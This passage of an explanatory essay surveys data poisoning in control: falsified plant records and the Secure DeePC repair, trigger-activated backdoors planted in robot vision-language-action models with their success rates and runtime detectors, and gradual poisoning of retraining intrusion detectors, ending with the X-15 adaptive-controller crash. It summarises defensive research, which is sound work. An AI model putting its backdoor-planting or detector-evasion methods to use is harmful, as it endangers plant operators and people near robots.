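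These tests easily caught an attack constrained only in the overall size of its changes. But Russo also simulated an attacker who took the tests into account. The falsified record of 500 steps changed the estimate considerably, yet the residuals, their correlations and a search for outliers revealed no anomaly. He suggests encrypting the data or adding a watermark, a hidden signal whose damage would reveal tampering.

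*Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) raises a related objection to studies that measure an attack by the size of its changes to the data. Large changes can leave a detector's score unchanged, so these studies may underestimate the threat.

### Protected records and fresh measurements

Better tests can't remove the problem entirely, because a falsified record of the reactor that shows −0.8x + u is identical to a true record of another plant whose coefficient really is −0.8. The designer needs knowledge from outside the record to tell which plant she has.

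Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson prove a general version in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026). They assume that the inputs and some of the outputs are in protected storage, while an attacker can alter the other outputs at will. Any detector that uses only the stored data and passes some clean dataset must then also pass some falsified dataset, because the two are identical. For example, the archive would hold the same numbers if two accurate thermometers agreed perfectly, or if the second read high and someone lowered its recorded values to match the first.

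Adding sensors does not solve this, even if the designer knows that the attacker has altered only a few of them. With a trusted model of how each sensor's reading depends on the plant's state, she could find the sensors that disagree with the rest. But in direct data-driven control, she has to learn that relationship from the same suspect data. Shinohara and colleagues prove that, for designs that must be safe in the worst case, the designer does best to ignore the unprotected records. The proof assumes an attacker with complete knowledge and no limit on the changes, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Against a weaker attacker, the unprotected records might still be useful.

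Their defence, Secure DeePC, uses new measurements to repair the old records. It builds on data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), which looks for a combination of recorded trajectories that matches the plant's last few measurements and continues in the best way. It then applies the corresponding inputs and repeats the search. Secure DeePC works in stages:

1. The controller starts with the protected records only, and adds a small random signal to its inputs so that the new data are varied enough.
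2. It uses the new measurements to learn how the unprotected outputs depend on the inputs and the protected outputs.
3. It applies this relationship to the old protected records and recalculates what the unprotected ones should have contained. Any difference from the stored values reveals tampering.
4. It continues with the repaired archive and all the outputs.

With one input and four state variables, 15 steps can provide enough variety. Shinohara and colleagues prove that the controller then performs as well as a predictive controller with the correct model. They illustrate the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, which falls over without control.

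The proof requires a linear plant without noise, enough protected sensors to determine the plant's full state, and live measurements that nobody has falsified. An intruder who also controlled the live sensors could corrupt the repair. During the first stage, before the repair is complete, the controller also can't enforce a limit on any output whose records were unprotected, such as the pressure in a vessel. Shinohara and colleagues therefore recommend protected storage for the records of every output that has a hard safety limit.

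## Robot models trained on poisoned demonstrations

Poisoned demonstrations can teach a robot a second behaviour, called a backdoor, that appears only when a signal chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, is present. Without the trigger, the robot does its normal work, so a cautious trial can miss the backdoor. Such a trial would probably expose a controller computed from falsified plant records, because that controller misbehaves as soon as it runs.

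Recent research on this threat focuses on vision-language-action (VLA) models. A VLA model receives camera images, a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and often the positions of the arm's joints, and computes the arm's next movements from them. OpenVLA, an open-source example, divides the range of each movement into 256 steps and predicts the movements one after another, as a language model predicts words. Newer models, such as OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, predict several movements at once and use continuous values instead of steps. All these models learn mainly by imitating demonstrations.

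### Where poisoned data can enter

Robot demonstrations take a lot of work to collect because a person usually has to guide the arm through each one. Developers therefore pool recordings from many robots, train a base model on them and publish it. Users then fine-tune it, continuing its training on a smaller set of demonstrations for their own robot and tasks. An attacker could add recordings to a shared dataset, alter a base model before it is published, or tamper with the fine-tuning if the user pays someone else to do it. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrustVLA* that end users cannot audit these steps.

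One bad record could spoil the reactor's single coefficient, but a large neural network has enough parameters to fit a few poisoned demonstrations almost separately from the rest. If the trigger never occurs in the clean demonstrations, they contain no examples that conflict with the planted response.

### Making a robot do a different task

Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves objects. It has four standard sets of ten tasks, and the tasks in one set, LIBERO-10, are longer.

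Earlier backdoors mostly made the robot fail or freeze. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor intended to make the robot complete a different task, chosen by the attacker. The researchers poisoned 4 per cent of the demonstrations. With the trigger present, OpenVLA completed the planted task in 75 per cent of runs, SpatialVLA in 52 per cent and π0-fast in 48 per cent, an average of 58.4 per cent. On LIBERO-10, the average was 28 per cent. Without the trigger, OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast completed their normal tasks in 88, 61 and 76 per cent of runs, respectively.

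*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that succeeded more often than Li and colleagues' attack with 1 per cent poisoned data. On the LIBERO-Spatial tasks, OpenVLA-OFT completed the planted task in 86.4 per cent of 500 runs with the trigger. Li and colleagues' attack reached 14.8 per cent with the same share of poisoned data. Without the trigger, the model poisoned by the newer attack completed its normal task in 95.2 per cent of 500 runs, compared with a published figure of 97.6 per cent for an unpoisoned model. Averaged over four models and all four sets of tasks, the newer attack's success rate was 78.2 per cent.

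The attacker in this study also controls the training run and has full access to the model, so the result does not show what someone could do just by poisoning 1 per cent of a public dataset. When Huang and colleagues trained on the mixed data in a more conventional way, the success rate fell to 68.8 per cent for the planted behaviour and 89.2 per cent for normal behaviour. Even in that test, they had used the model itself to prepare the poisoned recordings.

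### A backdoor in the base model

Fine-tuning on clean demonstrations can remove a backdoor from a base model. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that an older backdoor, BadVLA, scored only 31.7 per cent on LIBERO after such fine-tuning. They then put a backdoor in OpenVLA that scored 95.3 per cent after fine-tuning. Their attacker alters the model before its release and never sees the user's data. Fine-tuning left large parts of the network almost unchanged, and the clean demonstrations did not include the trigger, so they produced no error for training to correct.

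This score measures how thoroughly the trigger ruins the normal task. It is not comparable with the rates for completing a chosen task, because ruining a task is much easier.

### Tests on physical arms

Li and colleagues repeated their attack on a Franka arm controlled by π0-fast. The arm completed the planted task in 50 per cent of runs with the trigger and its normal task in 60 per cent of runs without it. An older backdoor that makes the gripper open worked in about 94 per cent of simulated runs with the same model but in only 20 per cent of runs on the arm.

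For each of four tasks, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones. With the trigger, the arm completed the planted task in 46 of 80 runs and failed at its instructed task in 72. Without the trigger, it failed at the instructed task in 32 of 80 runs, compared with 30 of 80 for a model trained only on clean data.

In the physical test by Zhou and colleagues, an unpoisoned model completed three tasks in only 29.3 per cent of runs. The poisoned model succeeded in 28.3 per cent of runs without the trigger and 5.3 per cent with it. The test's high score of 79.8 per cent therefore corresponds to about 23 extra failures in every 100 runs when the trigger is present.

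*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the position of the arm's joints at the start of a task as the trigger, which does not have to be visible to the camera. The researchers poisoned 10 per cent of the demonstrations for five tasks, such as opening a drawer, and trained five models on them. On a low-cost arm, starting from the trigger position made the task fail in about 90 to 98 per cent of runs, while success without the trigger dropped by at most 3.7 percentage points. In simulation, the failure rates ranged from 43 to 90 per cent. The lowest rates were on long tasks that two of the models failed about half the time even without poisoning, so the trigger had no visible effect there.

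This attacker can alter the training data but knows nothing about the model, so of the four studies, this one is the closest to the case of a poisoned public dataset. However, the attack needs ten times the share of poisoned data that Huang and colleagues used, and someone must later put the arm in the trigger position. Guo and colleagues suggest that a maintenance technician could do this. They also propose a legitimate use, in which a dataset's owner plants a harmless response to find out who has trained on the data.

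| Work | Effect of the trigger | Result in simulation | Result on a physical arm | Normal success on that arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Robot completes a chosen task | 58.4% | 50% | 60% |
| Huang and colleagues | Robot completes a chosen task | 78.2% | 57.5% | 60% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Normal task fails | 95.3% (score) | 79.8% (score) | 28.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | Normal task fails | 43–90% | 90–98% | 79–97% |

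The researchers set up all the physical tests themselves. None of these studies documents a backdoor in a robot working in a factory, warehouse or home.

### A sequence of movements and a wrong label

A backdoor in an image classifier only has to produce one wrong answer, such as the wrong name for a road sign, but a robot that carries out a planted task has to approach an object, grasp it, lift it, release it and leave it in a stable position. Errors can compound across these stages, as in any imitation. If each of the five stages succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the sequence succeeds only 77 per cent of the time.

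Huang and colleagues tested older attacks with 1 per cent poisoned data. The arm almost always approached the attacker's object, but under one attack, about half of all runs failed between lifting the object and releasing it. In another test, an older attack made the robot fail the instructed task in 94.2 per cent of runs but complete the attacker's task in only 35.6 per cent.

When a planted sequence does succeed, it is harder to recognise than a wrong label. *TMT* (2026), which presents a detector for backdoors in VLA models, explains that both normal and planted behaviour can include approaching an object or opening the gripper. Whether the movement is wrong depends on the instruction and what the robot does next. A limit on speed or force would not stop an arm from smoothly picking up the wrong cup.

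### Why acceptance tests miss backdoors

A buyer would normally test a robot on a sample of its tasks and accept it if it succeeded often enough. If poisoning lowered the success rate from 97.6 to 95.2 per cent, as it did on LIBERO-Spatial, the loss would be hard to notice in 100 trial runs, because chance alone typically moves the result by about two points in either direction. The buyer also seldom has an unpoisoned copy of the model for comparison.

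Longer tests help little if the trigger is rare. If it appears by chance in one scene in 10,000, a test of 500 runs has only a 5 per cent chance of including it. Even if it does appear, it would cause only one of about 25 failures, and the rest would have ordinary causes.

Held-back demonstrations have the same weakness because they normally come from the same clean recordings. Enough trial runs will reveal ordinary imitation errors, but a backdoor can stay inactive through any number of trials that don't include the trigger.

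### Simple defences

Compressing or blurring the camera images might destroy a visual trigger, and further training on clean data might overwrite the robot's response to it. Huang and colleagues tried all three defences on their simulated backdoor, which kept between 84 and 90 per cent of its original success. The robot's success in normal operation also fell, so part of the apparent protection may have come from the robot performing worse in general.

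Li and colleagues found that adding an instruction to perform only normal tasks stopped their backdoor completely, but also prevented the robot from completing any normal tasks. Using a language model to screen instructions for signs of a trigger interfered less with normal tasks, but reduced the backdoor's success rate on OpenVLA only from 75 to 55 per cent.

Cleaning the images does not stop an attack whose trigger is not in them. When Guo and colleagues halved the image quality, their attack still worked in 86 per cent of runs, while normal performance dropped sharply. Two other defences, one of which removes parts of the network, also had little effect.

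### Monitoring the model while it runs

Fu and colleagues monitor signals inside the model instead. Their defence needs no examples of the trigger:

1. The user records some clean runs, from which the software learns the normal range of a measure of the model's internal uncertainty.
2. If a new image takes this measure outside its normal range, the software covers small regions of the image in turn to find one whose removal brings the measure back.
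3. It fills in that region to match the surroundings and gives the repaired image to the model.
4. If it finds no such region, it switches to a fail-safe mode.

In simulation, the trigger eliminated all of the model's normal success under both attacks. With the defence, the loss fell to 7.0 per cent for BadVLA and 2.2 per cent for the backdoor that survives fine-tuning. The defence raised no false alarms in 4,000 clean runs. On a physical arm, the poisoned model succeeded in 1 of 30 runs on each of two tasks when the trigger was present. The defence raised this to 15 runs on the first task and 24 on the second. Without a trigger, the same poisoned model succeeded in 17 and 28 runs, and a clean model in 26 and 30.

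Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, also erase suspicious parts of the image. They observed that a poisoned model processes an image containing the trigger almost normally in its early layers and shifts its attention to the trigger only in the deeper ones. This may help explain why poisoning affects normal performance so little.

Both methods depend on the trigger occupying a limited part of the image, so neither would work if the trigger were an arm's starting position. Fu and colleagues explicitly exclude non-visual triggers and attackers who adapt to the defence.

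*TMT* later compared detectors on simulated tasks that they had not seen while learning what normal runs look like. The method of Fu and colleagues caught every run with BadVLA, an attack that makes the robot fail its task. Against an attack that leads the robot to a different goal, it caught 18 per cent of attacked runs and raised false alarms in 50.9 per cent of normal runs. On a physical arm, it caught none of the runs with this second attack. These figures come from the developers of a competing detector, who adapted the method to their own set-up.

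Their own detector, trained on three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested on the other seven, caught 100, 83.4 and 73.6 per cent of runs with three different attacks, with false alarms in 0.6, 8.6 and 0 per cent of normal runs. On a physical arm it made no mistakes on two new tasks, but 30 runs per task are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of about one in thirty.

On new tasks, most of these detections came from a part of the detector that the defender can't fully set up until they have caught one triggered run on a familiar task.

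False alarms matter more when triggers are rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the detector catches 83.4 per cent of such runs but raises a false alarm in 8.6 per cent of the others. It would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every triggered run it caught. Operators would probably start to ignore it.

*TMT* also tests a way to repair the model by training it to act the way it does without the trigger even when the trigger is present. In simulation, this raised the success rate on the instructed tasks under the three attacks from less than 1 per cent to between 92 and 96 per cent. But the training uses scenes that contain the trigger, so the defender must first identify the trigger.

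## Intrusion detectors that retrain on the data they accept

Many industrial plants run an anomaly detector, a separate program that compares sensor readings with a learned model of normal operation and warns operators when the two differ. It doesn't control the plant, but operators may rely on it to detect that a controller has gone wrong or that an intruder has falsified a sensor. The monitors for poisoned robot models learned normal behaviour once, from clean runs, but a detector in a water-treatment plant has to work for years while pumps wear and operators change the set points, the values the controllers aim for.

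If nobody updates the detector, ordinary changes cause false alarms. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites a comparison of two datasets recorded at the same test plant. The data had drifted enough between recordings to make a detector trained on the older dataset useless. Detectors that monitor network traffic have the same problem. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes a simulation at RWTH Aachen University that replaced a plant's cables with a wireless link. Interference on the link raised the standard deviation of the intervals between data packets from under 0.5 to over 1.4 milliseconds, enough to trigger false alarms although the process had not changed.

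The usual answer is to retrain the detector on recent readings. Checking them all by hand would take too long, so the software leaves out the readings that raised an alarm and treats the rest as normal. A gradual change raises no alarm, so it enters the training data whether a worn pump or an intruder caused it.

*Rethinking Spatio-Temporal Anomaly Detection* (2025) proposes updating a plant's model continually, because environmental changes, operators' interventions and adversarial activity soon make a fixed model obsolete. It is a vision paper and does not test the proposal. Of those three changes, adversarial activity is the one a detector should not adapt to. *METANOIA* (2025), which concerns intrusions into ordinary computers, describes how changes in users' habits can cause an unacceptable rate of false alarms in existing detectors, but simply adding incremental learning makes them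 worse at detecting intrusions.

### A band that follows the readings

Suppose a detector monitors the water level in a tank. It accepts a reading y if it lies within 5 cm of a running mean m, and then moves the mean a tenth of the way towards it:

m(t+1) = m(t) + 0.1(y(t) − m(t)).

The mean starts at 50 cm. An intruder who controls the sensor always reports a level 4 cm above the current mean. Every reading falls inside the band and raises the mean by 0.4 cm. After 50 readings the mean is 70 cm, and the detector accepts a reading of 74 cm, which it would have rejected at the start. If the mean had stayed at 50 cm, the fourth reading, 55.2 cm, would have raised an alarm.

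This detector follows any steady drift of up to 0.5 cm per reading, however far it goes and whatever causes it. A sensor that slowly loses its calibration could move the mean just as far.

Any true readings pull the mean back. If 15 per cent of the readings are false and the rest stay at 50 cm, the mean settles about 0.7 cm too high. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) studies a similar detector for network traffic, where an intruder supplies only some of the data. The theory predicted that, for one attack to succeed, the intruder would need to supply 15.2 per cent of the traffic. In the test, 14 per cent was too little and 16 per cent was enough. But someone who has taken over a level sensor supplies all of its readings, so only other instruments can contradict them.

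### The SWaT experiments

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai tested poisoning on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a short sequence of readings and reconstructs it. The network reconstructs familiar sequences well, so a large difference between the readings and the reconstruction suggests an anomaly. They scaled each signal so that its normal range had a width of 1, and usually set the alarm threshold at 0.2. They retrained the network on the new readings it accepted and the last part of the original training data.

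The simulated intruder knew everything about the detector but could falsify only one sensor, and the plant's controller received the same false values. The intruder aimed to make the retrained detector miss one particular attack. The false readings sent in preparation for that attack had to avoid raising an alarm, and the retrained detector had to keep accepting genuine normal readings.

The first tests used artificial wave signals. The poisoned detector accepted false readings that were off by as much as 0.9 if they stayed within the signal's normal range. Outside that range, it accepted errors of up to 0.5, the most that the network's output allowed. Poisoning the detector often took several times as much false data as the original training data. In a real plant, an attack this long would give the operators time to notice, and normal changes in the process might undo its effect.

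The researchers then used data from the Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) testbed, a small six-stage treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The dataset contains 51 sensor and actuator signals, recorded every second over seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. The researchers chose seven attacks that falsify a tank's water level, for example by reporting a low level so that water keeps flowing in until the tank overflows. Because they had no access to the plant, they imposed these attacks on recordings of normal operation. Each detector monitored only three or four signals.

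They calculated the false readings both by a simple step-by-step method and by numerical optimisation, and allowed each method up to 300 rounds. The table shows how many of the seven attacks escaped detection after retraining.

| Length of sequence (time steps) | Missed, simple method | Missed, optimisation | Most false samples needed, simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 11 |
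| 10 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 31 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 35 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 39 |

Longer sequences made poisoning harder and reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. Accuracy is usually measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are genuine, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Over all the SWaT attacks, the score fell from 0.846 for single readings to 0.824 for sequences of 40.

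Ten months earlier, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) had reached the opposite conclusion from the same dataset, finding that the detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks. Many of those attacks pushed a reading far beyond its normal range. When the researchers made the attacks smaller, poisoning worked for four. Adding two related signals, such as the states of a valve and a pump, blocked three of these, and lowering the alarm threshold blocked the fourth.

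In the later experiments, the detector for two of those three attacks monitored the same four signals, with the same sequence length and threshold, but one or two false samples were enough to poison it. The two studies scaled the data and constructed the attacks differently, so it is unclear which change reversed the result, but the added signals were not a dependable defence.

### When the controllers react

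In a running plant, the controllers respond to a false sensor reading and change the process, so other signals change too. Editing one signal in a recording doesn't reproduce this effect. For *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) therefore used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, with twenty controllers running. They devised four attacks that each falsified one sensor and forced the simulated plant to shut down.

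Without poisoning, the detector raised 73 to 349 alerts per attack. After poisoning with 4 to 11 false samples, it raised none in three of the attacks. In the fourth it raised 71, but only just before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

The controllers also made the attacks much harder to prepare. They corrected small disturbances, while large ones immediately tripped the safety limits, and the readings used to prepare an attack could shut the plant down too early. The researchers had to use data from repeated simulated attacks to train one model to predict how the other signals would respond and another to predict shutdowns. An intruder could hardly practise like this on a working plant, and would need a good simulator of it.

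The intruder's knowledge of the detector also mattered. In tests on artificial signals, false readings designed for the autoencoder failed in all 70 trials against a detector with a different kind of network, although they did bring the attack closer to escaping detection.

### Attack records filed as normal

Attack readings can also enter an archive by accident, for example when someone labels the wrong hours as normal. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested eleven detectors on SWaT data after mixing attack readings into the supposedly normal training data, in amounts from 1 to 10 per cent of the clean data. They trained each detector once and did not simulate repeated retraining. The table gives five of their results.

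| Detector | F1, clean training data | Attacks missed, clean training data | Lowest F1, contaminated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor (compares a reading with its nearest neighbours) | 0.88 | 14% | 0.22 |
| Autoencoder for single readings | 0.87 | 20% | 0.57 |
| Principal component analysis (fits overall linear patterns) | 0.81 | 31% | 0.77 |
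| Isolation forest (separates unusual readings by random splits) | 0.73 | 42% | 0.73 |

At just 1 per cent contamination, the sequence autoencoder's score fell to about 0.44. The isolation forest's score did not fall, but it missed 42 per cent of the attack readings even with clean data. Adding small random noise to normal records did little harm to any detector.

The collapse of the nearest-neighbour method may be exaggerated. Ozbek and colleagues divided most of the data at random, so readings taken seconds apart could land in both the training and test sets. An attack reading in the test set could then look normal because the contaminated training data contained a near-copy of it, whereas a new attack would have no such copy.

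The results still suggest how retraining on missed attacks could weaken a detector. About 12 per cent of the readings in this dataset come from attacks. If a detector missed a fifth of them and raised few false alarms, nearly 3 per cent of the data it accepted would be attack readings, and retraining would treat them all as normal. Only 1 per cent was enough to halve the sequence autoencoder's score. However, a real plant should have far fewer attacks, and the readings that a detector misses are probably those most like normal ones. When Ozbek and colleagues added only the attack readings closest to the normal average, the same autoencoder lost much less accuracy at levels up to 5 per cent.

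### Frozen references and trusted data

One safeguard is to keep a copy of the original model and compare each new version with it. In the tank example, the plant could keep the first mean, 50 cm, and raise an alarm when the running mean moves more than 10 cm away. The intruder would trigger the alarm at the 26th reading. Until then the detector would accept levels up to about 65 cm, so the safeguard limits the total shift but doesn't prevent it.

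Genuine drift of more than 10 cm would raise the same alarm, and someone would then have to inspect the tank and decide whether to adopt a new reference. Following drift still conflicts with resisting poisoning, but a person with other evidence now decides whether to accept large changes.

Fewer updates would make such checks more practical. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), malware classifiers retrained only after drift was detected did about as well as those retrained at every interval. But a drift test detects only that the data have changed, not whether the cause is wear or falsification, so an intruder who shifts the data gradually could trigger the retraining.

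Engineers can also test each retrained detector on trusted recordings before putting it into service. The recordings need to include attacks as well as normal operation, including one attack similar to the one the intruder is preparing. The poisoned detectors of Kravchik and colleagues would have passed a test on normal operation alone, because the researchers counted a poisoning as successful only if the detector still accepted genuine normal readings.

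Mixing trusted data into the training set gives limited protection, since every retraining in those experiments already included clean data from the original set. Ozbek and colleagues also set every alarm threshold on clean, labelled data that included attacks, and several of their detectors still lost more than half of their F1 score. However, the same labelled data would probably have revealed the loss, and an engineer could then have kept the previous version of the detector.

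### Limits on each update

In the tank example, limiting the mean's movement to 0.1 cm per reading would make a 20 cm shift take 200 readings instead of 50. It would also reduce the fastest genuine drift the detector can follow from 0.5 to 0.1 cm per reading, so faster wear would cause false alarms again. Such a limit slows the shift but doesn't restrict its final size. Robust fitting, which protects a demand model from a few bad records, has a similar weakness, because after a slow enough shift most of the recent records match the false values.

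The alarm threshold has much the same effect as a limit on updates, because readings that exceed it never enter the training data. When Kravchik and colleagues lowered it from 0.2 to 0.1 on three SWaT attacks, poisoning took more samples and often did not succeed within the 300 rounds. They could lower it to 0.05 without false alarms on the SWaT data, but those data cover seven days of normal operation and contain little wear. On the artificial signals, an intruder with unlimited time could make the detector accept any attack within the network's output range.

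They also ran two detectors in parallel, one reading sequences of 2 steps and the other sequences of 22, and counted an alarm from either one. To hide a false reading off by 0.5, the intruder needed 8 samples against the first detector alone, 5 against the second alone and 62 against both. This test used only artificial signals. Two different kinds of network might be even harder to poison together, given the 70 failed trials.

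### Checks against the physical balance

If more water flows into a tank than out of it, the level must rise. In a tank with a floor area of 2 m², an inflow of 3 m³ an hour and an outflow of 2 m³ an hour, the level should rise by 50 cm an hour. If the level sensor shows no change for two hours, its reading is 100 cm below the expected level, and a 1 per cent error in the inflow meter would explain only 3 cm of that. Retraining cannot alter this check, because the check depends on the tank's dimensions and not on a learned model of normal readings.

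The balance could still miss a slow falsification, because over a day the same meter error adds up to 36 cm, which would hide a false change of 4 cm. But an intruder who wanted to overflow the tank would eventually have to conceal a large rise within a few hours, and the balance would show that even if the learned detector had already adapted.

Unlike a fixed balance equation, a neural network given the flow, valve and pump signals learns how they relate to the level from the same data, and retraining can change what it has learned. This may be why the four-signal detectors failed in the later SWaT experiments. Kravchik and colleagues did not test a fixed balance equation, so its advantage here is inferred from the physics.

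Fixed rules alone are not enough either. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues cite work in which simulated attackers evaded both a neural-network detector and added rule checkers on two public datasets. In the tank example, an intruder who also controlled the inflow meter could make it report 2 m³ an hour, and the balance check would pass while the tank filled. Kravchik and colleagues warn that redundant sensors often share a location, physical protection and a supplier, so the same intruder may be able to reach them all. A balance check therefore protects better if at least one of its instruments is in a different place and sends its readings over a separate connection.

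## The X-15 accident of 1967: a controller tuned by its own signals

A detector that retrains on the readings it accepts may fail to raise an alarm, but it doesn't move anything. If a controller adjusts itself while it runs, a misleading signal can change its actions within seconds. On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force died when his rocket plane, an X-15, broke up over California. It was the only one of the three X-15s with an adaptive controller, Minneapolis-Honeywell's MH-96. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) still described the crash as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

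The MH-96 adjusted three gains, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, by a fixed rule that engineers had written, so it did not use machine learning in today's sense. But the rule had the same weakness as many controllers that learn while operating. It relied on signals from inside the loop to show whether a gain was right, and those signals also responded to other things.

### Raising the gain until the loop oscillates

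A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet (14 km), and the X-15's rocket engine could take it above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air for the tail surfaces to push against. The same tail movement had a strong effect at low altitude and almost none at the highest altitudes, so no single gain suited the whole flight.

The reactor from the first section can illustrate the problem if its heating and cooling vary in strength. Let x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + bu(t), where b is the control effectiveness and u = −kx. The loop factor is 1.2 − bk, and the temperature swings more and more widely once bk exceeds 2.2. The highest usable gain, or critical gain, is 2.2 when b is 1 and 11 when b is 0.2. An engineer who doesn't know b could find the critical gain by raising k until the oscillations stop dying out.

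The MH-96 used this principle, as Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*:

1. The pilot's stick set a desired rate of rotation. The controller multiplied the difference between this and the measured rate by the gain, and moved the tail surfaces accordingly.
2. A filter picked out any oscillation at the frequency where the loop was expected to become unstable.
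3. A circuit compared the strength of that oscillation with a fixed reference.
4. If the oscillation was weaker than the reference, motors raised the gain. If it was stronger, they lowered it.

The designers didn't need accurate aerodynamic data or measurements of the air. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the aircraft responded to the stick in nearly the same way in almost all aerodynamic flight conditions. Pilots rated the MH-96 about the same as the simpler system on the other two planes, except in thin air, where it was clearly better.

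Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's movements all contained some oscillation at the chosen frequency, so they could lower the gain even when it was not too high. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, and the gain then rose although the loop was already unstable.

Too little movement also caused trouble. The mechanical controls had some slack, so very small commands never reached the tail. During development, NASA engineers saw the gain drift above its critical value while the aircraft was steady, and then the controls shake when a larger disturbance took up the slack. They reduced the shaking by limiting the speed of the servos and making the gain fall faster.

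The gain differed from its critical value on every flight. Pilots seldom noticed, because even the minimum gain gave acceptable handling in the atmosphere. But on two flights the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above critical, and the plane briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and the pitch commands had used all of the surfaces' available movement.

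### Flight 3-65

Outside the atmosphere, small thrusters turned the aircraft. To save propellant, the MH-96 switched them on automatically when the average gain reached 90 per cent, which normally meant that the air was thin, and switched them off when it fell to 60 per cent. A false reduction in gain could therefore turn off the thrusters when the pilot needed them.

The table follows the timeline that Barshi, Statler and Orr give in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

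| Minutes and seconds after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | The motor of an experiment in the right wingtip pod begins to arc, which causes electrical noise until 3:46 |
| 1:21 | Adams reports warning lights for the flight-data computer and instruments |
| 1:27 | He switches his main attitude instrument to a precision mode |
| 1:33–1:53 | He rocks the wings for an experiment, further than planned, and the nose starts to drift to the right |
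| 2:44 | Ground control tells him he is at the top of the climb |
| 2:58 | He takes direct control of the thrusters with the left-hand stick |
| 3:32 | He reports that the aircraft seems "squirrelly" |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 4:30 | The tail surfaces begin a sustained oscillation |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The electrical noise repeatedly drove the gains down, so the automatic thrusters were off for most of the time above the atmosphere. Adams had no warning light to show that they were off. When the thrusters first switched off, the tail surfaces still worked well enough to hide the loss, and later the thrusters happened to come back on just before each manoeuvre he had to perform, as Thompson and Welsh point out.

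After Adams took the left-hand stick, he apparently misread the attitude instrument and turned the nose further from the direction of flight. By about 240,000 feet the plane was flying sideways, and it entered a spin at nearly five times the speed of sound.

During the spin, the large commands and fast rotation masked the signals that would normally have lowered the gains, and all three gains reached their maximum. The yaw damper also cut out because a circuit designed to detect a broken gyroscope disconnected the yaw measurement when the rotation exceeded 20 degrees a second. Adams steered against the spin, and some combination of his controls and the plane's natural stability stopped it at about 120,000 feet.

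The aircraft was falling into denser air with a pitch gain suited to almost no air. This is like keeping the gain at 11 in the reactor example after b has returned to 1, which gives a loop factor of −9.8. On the X-15, the oscillation stopped growing when the tail surfaces reached their maximum speed of 26 degrees a second. They swung back and forth through 20 degrees, so each full cycle took about a second and a half. Engineers call such a self-sustaining oscillation a limit cycle. Surfaces moving at their maximum speed lag behind the commands, so their corrections come too late and keep the oscillation going.

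The MH-96 should have lowered the gain in response, but the large signals still prevented it. Adams lost effective control of both pitch and roll. The plane broke up at about 60,000 feet, seventeen seconds after the oscillation began.

### What investigators blamed

In January 1968, the joint Air Force and NASA accident board reported that the cockpit instruments had worked properly and that Adams had lost control because of distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. It considered the electrical disturbance a contributing factor that had degraded the controls and added to his workload. During the flight, nobody on the ground had been able to see which way the nose was pointing. The board recommended sending heading data to the control room and screening future X-15 pilots for vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*.

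The NASA Engineering and Safety Center's 2014 review placed more of the blame on equipment and management. Barshi and colleagues, three of its four authors, traced the accident to the arcing experiment, which managers had not required anyone to test under flight conditions. Before the plane reached its peak altitude, ground control had several signs of trouble, including noise in all the telemetry, the warning lights and a report that the pitch and roll dampers had disengaged. The ground controllers still kept telling Adams that the flight was going well. Barshi and colleagues think he would very likely have survived if the ground controllers had aborted the mission.

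They also criticise the attitude instrument, which showed different information in its two modes. Adams's control movements suggest he was reading it as if it were in normal mode. He had no reliable backup at high altitude when the flight-data computer malfunctioned. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also describe instrumentation failures, whereas the board found that the instruments had worked properly.

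Barshi and colleagues call the vertigo theory speculation. They found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experiments, though this doesn't rule it out during the descent. They still attribute some errors to Adams, including not disengaging the MH-96 when he took the left-hand stick. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation, which they believe destroyed the aircraft.

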